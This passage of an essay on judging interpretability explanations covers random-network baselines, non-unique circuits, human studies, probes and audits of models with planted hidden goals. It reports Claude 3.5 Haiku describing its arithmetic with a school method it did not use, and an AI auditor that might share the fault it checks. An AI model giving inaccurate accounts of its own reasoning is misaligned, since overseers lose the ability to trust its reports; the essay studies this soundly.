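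Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a network has to learn anything to pass this test. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then on versions of those models with random weights. Some versions kept the trained model's token vectors, and others randomized those too. As a control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of each token, so the same word gave a different input each time it appeared.

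In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Standard measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations were also often similar for the two versions. A researcher with only these numbers could easily have concluded that a random network contained many meaningful features.

The labels may still have been correct. A random network turns the same word into much the same activations every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word "snake", and the label "snake" will be correct. But easily labelled features don't show that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves, and suggest that an autoencoder may be describing a random network's simple computation quite faithfully.

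They also found a difference that the standard scores don't show. They used entropy, which ID3 uses to measure how mixed a group is, to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things.

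The result doesn't hold everywhere. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers found that label scores distinguished trained models from random ones well. On chess games, autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a word such as "serendipitous" is already rare and meaningful before any network processes it, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

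### Several explanations for one network

Another reason for doubt is that the same method can produce different explanations of the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random initialization. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs.

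The other 70 per cent may still be accurate. Shapiro's program produced 50 different trees that were all correct on every chess position, and both pairs of corners explain the tic-tac-toe board. One autoencoder might have a feature for cars where another has separate features for sports cars and vans, and both could be accurate. But the result weakens any claim that something is absent. If an auditor finds no feature for deception, a second run might have produced one.

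Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for activations that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts, and found that more than one algorithm passed this test.

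Even a simple task can have rival algorithms. Suppose a network must output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check for the first without the second and for the second without the first. Both methods give the same answers, so an observer has to look inside the network to tell which one it uses, and Méloux and colleagues found that even this is not always enough.

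These networks were tiny. A larger one might allow fewer competing explanations because it has to do many things at once, but it also has far more parts from which someone could assemble a rival circuit, and nobody can list all the candidates to check. The path through the tic-tac-toe tree shows which pair of corners the program used, whereas a network has no such record.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

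A clear example of a convincing but unfaithful explanation comes from a language model that described its own working. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other finds the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95.

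When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Every step is correct, and a mathematics teacher would accept the explanation. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

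Testing the model on more sums might not reveal the difference, because the two methods give the same answer whenever both work and can even make the same mistake. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does a model that gets the last digit right but estimates the total a little too low.

The evidence for the two processes comes from attribution graphs, which capture only part of what a model does, so this account may be incomplete too. But researchers probably didn't choose it because it sounded right, since the school method is far more familiar.

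The example also suggests a danger in screening explanations for plausibility. When a network solves a problem in an unfamiliar way, the true explanation will look odd and readers will be inclined to discard it. Screening does little harm when the network works as readers expect, but it serves auditors worst because they most need to know about the unfamiliar cases.

### What the available checks can rule out

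Researchers can test an explanation without relying on whether anyone finds it convincing. The most direct way is to change a part that the explanation includes and see whether the output changes as predicted. Supporting factors like those that impressed Gamberger and Lavrač's doctors would fail this test, because changing them wouldn't change the rule's answer.

A part that has no effect when changed alone may still matter, as when two circuits can each produce a behaviour. On the board with an X in every corner, removing any single X leaves a sufficient pair in place, so the tree's answer stays the same. Someone who tried the corners one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered, but removing all four changes the answer. The results of interventions also apply only to the cases researchers test. In the message tree, the thread decides the answer when the author is unknown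 and otherwise has no effect.

Random baselines instead test whether a method would score just as well on a network that had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend running them routinely. The baselines take little effort and guard against mistaking a property of language, or of the method, for a discovery about the network. But they test the method as a whole, so a method can easily beat the baseline and still mislabel a particular feature, or only match it and still produce accurate labels.

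*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses artificial data built from known features, which allows a stricter check. The same check can't be done on a real language model because there is no list of its true features to compare against.

Held-out prediction means using an explanation to predict what happens on inputs that played no part in producing it. Craven did this for whole trees, and Tigges and colleagues did it for single neurons, using new text that a model wrote from descriptions of the neurons. This test rules out explanations that only summarise a set of examples. But if the new inputs resemble the old ones, rare cases will again have little effect on the result, as in the calculation about the 200 patients. Predicting outputs also cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answer.

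| Check | What success rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The part has no influence on these cases | Other parts do the same job, or another circuit fits equally well |
| Random baseline | The method scores as well on an untrained network | Individual labels are wrong |
| Held-out prediction | The explanation fits only the examples behind it | It fails on rare cases, or the network uses a different mechanism |

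The checks have different enough weaknesses that they work better together. Gao and colleagues' work on the bracket circuit is a good example to follow because it combined interventions with a prediction about long lists. A wrong explanation could pass the intervention test through a lucky choice of parts, but it would be much less likely to also predict a specific, unexpected error.

An explanation that passed all three checks would still leave open whether the model's reasons were good ones, which is what Kononenko's doctors wanted to know. The doctors were right to judge this using their medical knowledge, provided that the reasons they were shown were the ones the model used.

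## Should explanations be judged by what they enable?

Kononenko's doctors had a reason to study an explanation because they had to decide whether to rely on a diagnosis. Other people want to predict a model's next answer, correct its mistakes or repair it. Leaf counts, label scores and expert approval don't directly measure whether an explanation helps with any of these tasks. The obvious way to measure this is to give everyone the same task, give only some of them the explanation, and compare how well the two groups do.

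### The human window

The idea goes back to Donald Michie's work on chess. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes his account of a demonstration at a 1977 conference in Toronto. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move for every position in which a king and queen face a king and rook, and stored all four million or so in a table. The side with the queen can win from almost any position, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. Two International Masters played the queen's side against the table and repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but Thompson couldn't tell them, because the table paired positions with moves and contained nothing like a plan.

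A short program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end is easy to understand, but a person can't carry it out because human memory gives out after a few moves. With a printed table that lists the right move for each position, anyone could look up the move but would have no idea why it was right. Programs that group positions by recognisable features, or divide the endgame into stages with a goal for each, fall between these extremes. Michie's "human window" is the range in which a person can both understand a program and carry it out.

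A program that people can't understand can still be valuable. Michie reported that the 177-node tree that prompted his "total blackout" remark ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand.

Thompson's table also shows a problem with judging explanations by what they enable. A beginner who consulted the printed directory during play would play this endgame perfectly without understanding any of it. Any definition that equates understanding with better performance has to exclude this case.

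### Understanding as better performance

In 1988 Michie proposed that the best kind of learning program would teach people what it had learned, so that they did better than people who had studied only the examples. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a measure of comprehensibility, based on how accurately people apply a program to new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues later adapted this measure. People study the program briefly, then work without it. This rules out the directory, because nobody can memorise its four million moves.

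The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. Their task was a made-up chemistry problem with the same structure as a family tree, in which the hidden rule corresponded to "grandparent". Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After they read the rules that a learning program had found, their average rose to 5.24. Students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

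Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would have earned 2.5 points on average. The low first score probably reflects students who answered "don't know". Even measured from 2.5, the improvement is large, and it is good evidence against the idea that people generally fail to understand learned rules. But there were only four rules, and the readers already knew the notation.

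A companion experiment with 78 students is relevant to the labelling of features. Students who could name the relation that a set of rules defined answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", the hardest relation, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking students to think of a name before they answered did not help, so finding the right name may be a sign of understanding rather than a way to achieve it.

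In Michie's example from outside the laboratory, the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen helped to write rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases, which were right for 83 per cent of 376 new cases. Rules that a program had learned from 307 examples misclassified only one of the 376. Jacobsen improved his own rules until they reached 93 per cent, then gave them up and adopted the program's as his reference material. He evidently found the program's rules worth using, but Michie doesn't report how accurately he diagnosed plants with them, so we can't tell how much they helped him.

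### When a correct explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, allowed for the possibility that an explanation makes people worse at a task. They define its effect as

$$E = C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}}$$

where the two terms are people's average accuracy on new cases after learning with and without the explanation. A negative value means that the explanation did harm.

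Their experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players compete for territories on three islands. Everyone practised on sample positions and saw the right answers, and half also received explanations based on rules a program had learned. The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty, and the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. The rule for winning in three moves takes seven clauses when written out in full.

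Among 58 online participants, 29 in each group, the explanations improved people's play in positions they could win in two moves. The explanations had no detectable effect on one-move wins and made people significantly worse at three-move wins.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. People must be able to learn the explanation, and applying it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. In their view, the seven-clause rule was too much to learn, and the one-move rule saved no effort.

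The experiment is weak evidence for the exact limits. The researchers estimated how many clauses people could learn partly from what participants in the same study wrote, so they did not test that limit independently. They also analysed only participants with middling initial scores, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The finding of harm still matters because the three-move rule was correct. An explanation can be faithful to a program and leave its readers worse off than if they had practised without it.

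### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People learning a game want to play it well themselves, while people supervising a model need to know when to follow it and when to overrule it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, a formula that adds up weighted attributes. Some had a model that used two attributes, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Only half of each group could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

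For each of 12 test apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

As the researchers had expected, people who could see the two-attribute formula guessed its predictions best. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had similar results.

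This probably happened because the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

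The apartment study creates a problem for defining comprehensibility by performance. Muggleton's test measures whether people can apply a model to new cases, and Barez and colleagues propose a similar prediction test for explanations of networks. But people in the apartment study became better at predicting the model and worse at catching its errors. For someone whose job is to catch errors, the ability to predict the model is another proxy for the ability they need.

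The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on the task, so their results may not apply to engineers. An engineer looking for faults in the two-attribute formula might notice that it adds the same amount for every bathroom and leaves out bedrooms. But a control-room supervisor may be more like the participants than like an engineer. According to van Emden and Vellino, the Hoogovens operators were at first tempted to intervene when the automatic system was working well, and later waited too long to intervene.

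People may also need different explanations of the same facts. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a doctor asking why a patient caught a disease may need to hear about the patient's medical condition, while the patient may need to hear about their own habits. An explanation can therefore be useful for one purpose but not another, so a claim that it is useful means little without a stated purpose.

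### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

One practical purpose of interpreting neural networks is to detect harmful requests. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect a network's activations on requests labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. They can use this sum as a detector without knowing what the network's other features mean.

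There was good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to do better than probes. A probe can pick up accidental differences between the groups, such as the writing style of the harmful examples, and then fail on requests written in another style. If an autoencoder finds the network's real concepts, a detector built from a few of them should depend less on these differences.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders by using them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also require little compute. Because of this result and related work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders.

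Another group had a similar experience, described in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*. Promising results repeatedly fooled the researchers at first, but the improvements disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. They had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, which makes the negative result more credible. A researcher who had checked only that the features worked, and not whether something simpler worked as well, would have reported a success.

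Neither result shows that the features are false. A feature could describe the network correctly and still add nothing to a detector that already has labelled examples. But there are other reasons to doubt many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, reports a test on artificial data in which autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features.

### Looking for a planted fault

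Probes have an advantage when researchers know what they are looking for and can label examples of it. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no examples to label. A catalogue of features could help more in that case, because the auditor can browse it for anything suspicious.

The hidden-goal exercise that Nanda described is a test of what explanations enable. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. The exercise is a better test than most label scores because the teams had to find an answer that the organisers already knew.

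The autoencoder's contribution is harder to determine. Ai's formula for the effect of an explanation requires knowing how the same auditors would have done without the tool, and we don't know that. The fastest team may have been the most skilled, and other teams also found the goal.

Repeating the exercise with a few more teams wouldn't settle the matter. Even if a tool raised a team's chance of finding a fault from 50 to 80 per cent, a comparison of four teams with the tool and four without it would show no advantage for the tool about 28 per cent of the time. A convincing test needs many auditors or many planted faults. It should also include some models with no fault, because otherwise a tool that makes auditors suspicious of everything would score well.

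Shone and Dunlap's auditor used neurons to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is some further evidence that reading a network's internals can help. But these faults were also planted, and a fault that developed during ordinary training might be harder to recognise.

### The turn to practical tasks

Results like these help explain why Nanda's team announced its move to "pragmatic" interpretability in December 2025. Barez and colleagues count this as one of six current approaches, alongside "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism. They describe the pragmatic approach as oriented towards "proxy tasks". These are still proxies, but unlike a count of active features, the outcome of a task can show that an explanation is useless.

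In 2026 Orgad and colleagues called for a similar change across the field. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues argued the field lacks criteria based on whether anyone can act on its findings, and observed that few findings had concretely improved performance.

Aghzal and colleagues applied this standard to a fault in web agents, which are language models that operate websites. The agent has to choose from a list of the actions possible on a page, but sometimes it invents one instead. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. The researchers ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites and collected 2,071 actions, of which 32.6 per cent were invented.

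They trained linear probes to predict this mistake from the model's activations. Before the model had written anything, the best probe gave a higher score to an invented action than to a valid one about 80 per cent of the time. They then steered the model by shifting its activations along a probe's direction as it worked. They also tried finding the components responsible and strengthening or weakening them, as circuit research would suggest.

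| Method | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along a probe's direction | 85% | 7% |
| Best adjustment of components | 8.9% | 2.4% |

If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would fix about 574 and break about 98, while adjusting components would fix about 60 and break about 34. Judged by usefulness, steering is clearly better.

Yet the researchers don't regard it as a full explanation. Steering lost much of its effect when they slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions. Using ready-made sparse autoencoders, they found no interpretable features that guided the invented actions. The model also didn't always depend on the same part of the prompt. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same item earlier and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

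### Useful without being understood

The steering result is good evidence for the objection that usefulness on one task may not show understanding. Like Thompson's table, the probe's direction works where someone has prepared it and offers little guidance elsewhere. If the researchers had understood why the agent invents actions, they could probably have predicted that a new list format would weaken the remedy.

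But a practical test exposed the weakness. Someone who judges explanations by use can require them to work under conditions their creators did not prepare for, such as a new format, a different website or a task that another team chooses. A shallow explanation will tend to fail as the tests become more varied. The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on a single benchmark, but a much weaker one against practical tests in general.

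More testing can't fully close the gap between passing tests and understanding, because a large enough collection of separate tricks could pass any fixed set of tests, as the chess table would pass any test on its own endgame. Understanding also includes knowing where an explanation stops applying, and researchers can test this only by asking for a prediction of failure, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket circuit.

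### Research that pays off late

The other main objection is that judging research by its immediate uses would stop work that needs time to become useful. The history of decision trees provides an example. Earl Hunt and colleagues published the method behind ID3 in 1966. According to Michie, computer scientists overlooked it, possibly because Hunt was a psychologist and the work appeared in "the wrong subculture". In 1978 Quinlan, who had assisted Hunt as a doctoral student, extended Hunt's method to solve a programming exercise that Michie had set for a class at Stanford. By the mid-1980s, Michie wrote, ID3 was the basis of every commercially viable system of its kind. A reviewer judging Hunt's work by its practical results in 1970 would have given it very little credit.

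This shows that early uselessness is weak evidence against an idea. We can't tell from one case how many equally neglected ideas deserved their neglect, because people rarely write about those. Anyone could also have tested Hunt's method in 1966 by running it on new examples and counting the errors, whereas a vague promise of future benefits can't be tested that way.

The same demand is reasonable for basic research on networks. Researchers who describe a circuit need not improve a product this year, but they should be able to name something that would turn out differently if they were wrong. Google DeepMind's decision about autoencoders was about priorities and doesn't prove that the method can never help. A team can reasonably stop work on a method that others continue to study.

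### AI systems as readers

The human tests all assume that a person reads the explanation. The limits in Ai's experiment came from human memory, and an AI system can read far more than seven clauses. If it can also use the explanation to predict a network's behaviour or find its faults, it may not matter that the full explanation is too complex for a person to follow.

Some definitions of interpretability already judge explanations by what they enable. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention one by Dhurandhar and colleagues, which measures how much one model's performance improves when it uses information from another. The model that improves is usually a person but doesn't have to be, so a circuit with 10,000 parts could be interpretable to a machine.

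Automated reading of explanations is already common. In Tigges and colleagues' study, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a model then used them to write text that strongly activated those neurons. This result doesn't show whether a person could have used the descriptions as well as the model did.

When an AI system reads a network's circuits and summarizes them for a person, the summary is a new explanation, separate from the network, and it can be plausible without being faithful. The person no longer has to read the circuits but now has to decide whether to trust the summary.

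Scores from automated tests are an uncertain basis for that trust. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that "pipeline choices" dominate the variation in automated interpretability scores, so a high score may reflect the test's setup as much as the explanation's quality. If the same model writes the descriptions and judges them, it may also repeat its own misunderstandings. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks and propose guardrails for automated work.

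Checking a sample by hand helps, but it can miss many errors. Suppose an AI system describes 10,000 neurons, and a person checks 100 of the descriptions at random and finds no mistakes. At 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or 300 wrong descriptions. A random sample would also probably miss errors concentrated in the few neurons that mattered most, which might happen if the AI system shared the fault it was supposed to find.

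People can check a summary more easily when it has consequences they can test. Jacobsen didn't need to follow the program's search through 307 soybean cases, because he could see how well its rules worked on 376 new ones. Likewise, if an AI reader reports that a certain phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, someone can type the phrase and see what happens. This takes a minute, even though finding the phrase may have taken an enormous amount of reading. For claims like this, AI readers greatly relax the limit set by how much a person can read.

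They could also direct a person's attention without drawing the conclusion. In the apartment study, a note that an apartment was unusual removed most of the harm done by showing people the formula. An AI reader that flagged odd cases might help a supervisor more than one that gave a fluent account of the whole network. Researchers could test this with a similar experiment comparing supervisors who receive flags, summaries or neither.

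A report that nothing is wrong is the hardest kind to check, because it gives a person nothing to test. The best available check is to plant faults in copies of the network and count how many the AI reader finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, people can place some trust in its clean reports for faults of that kind, but much less for faults that nobody has thought to plant.
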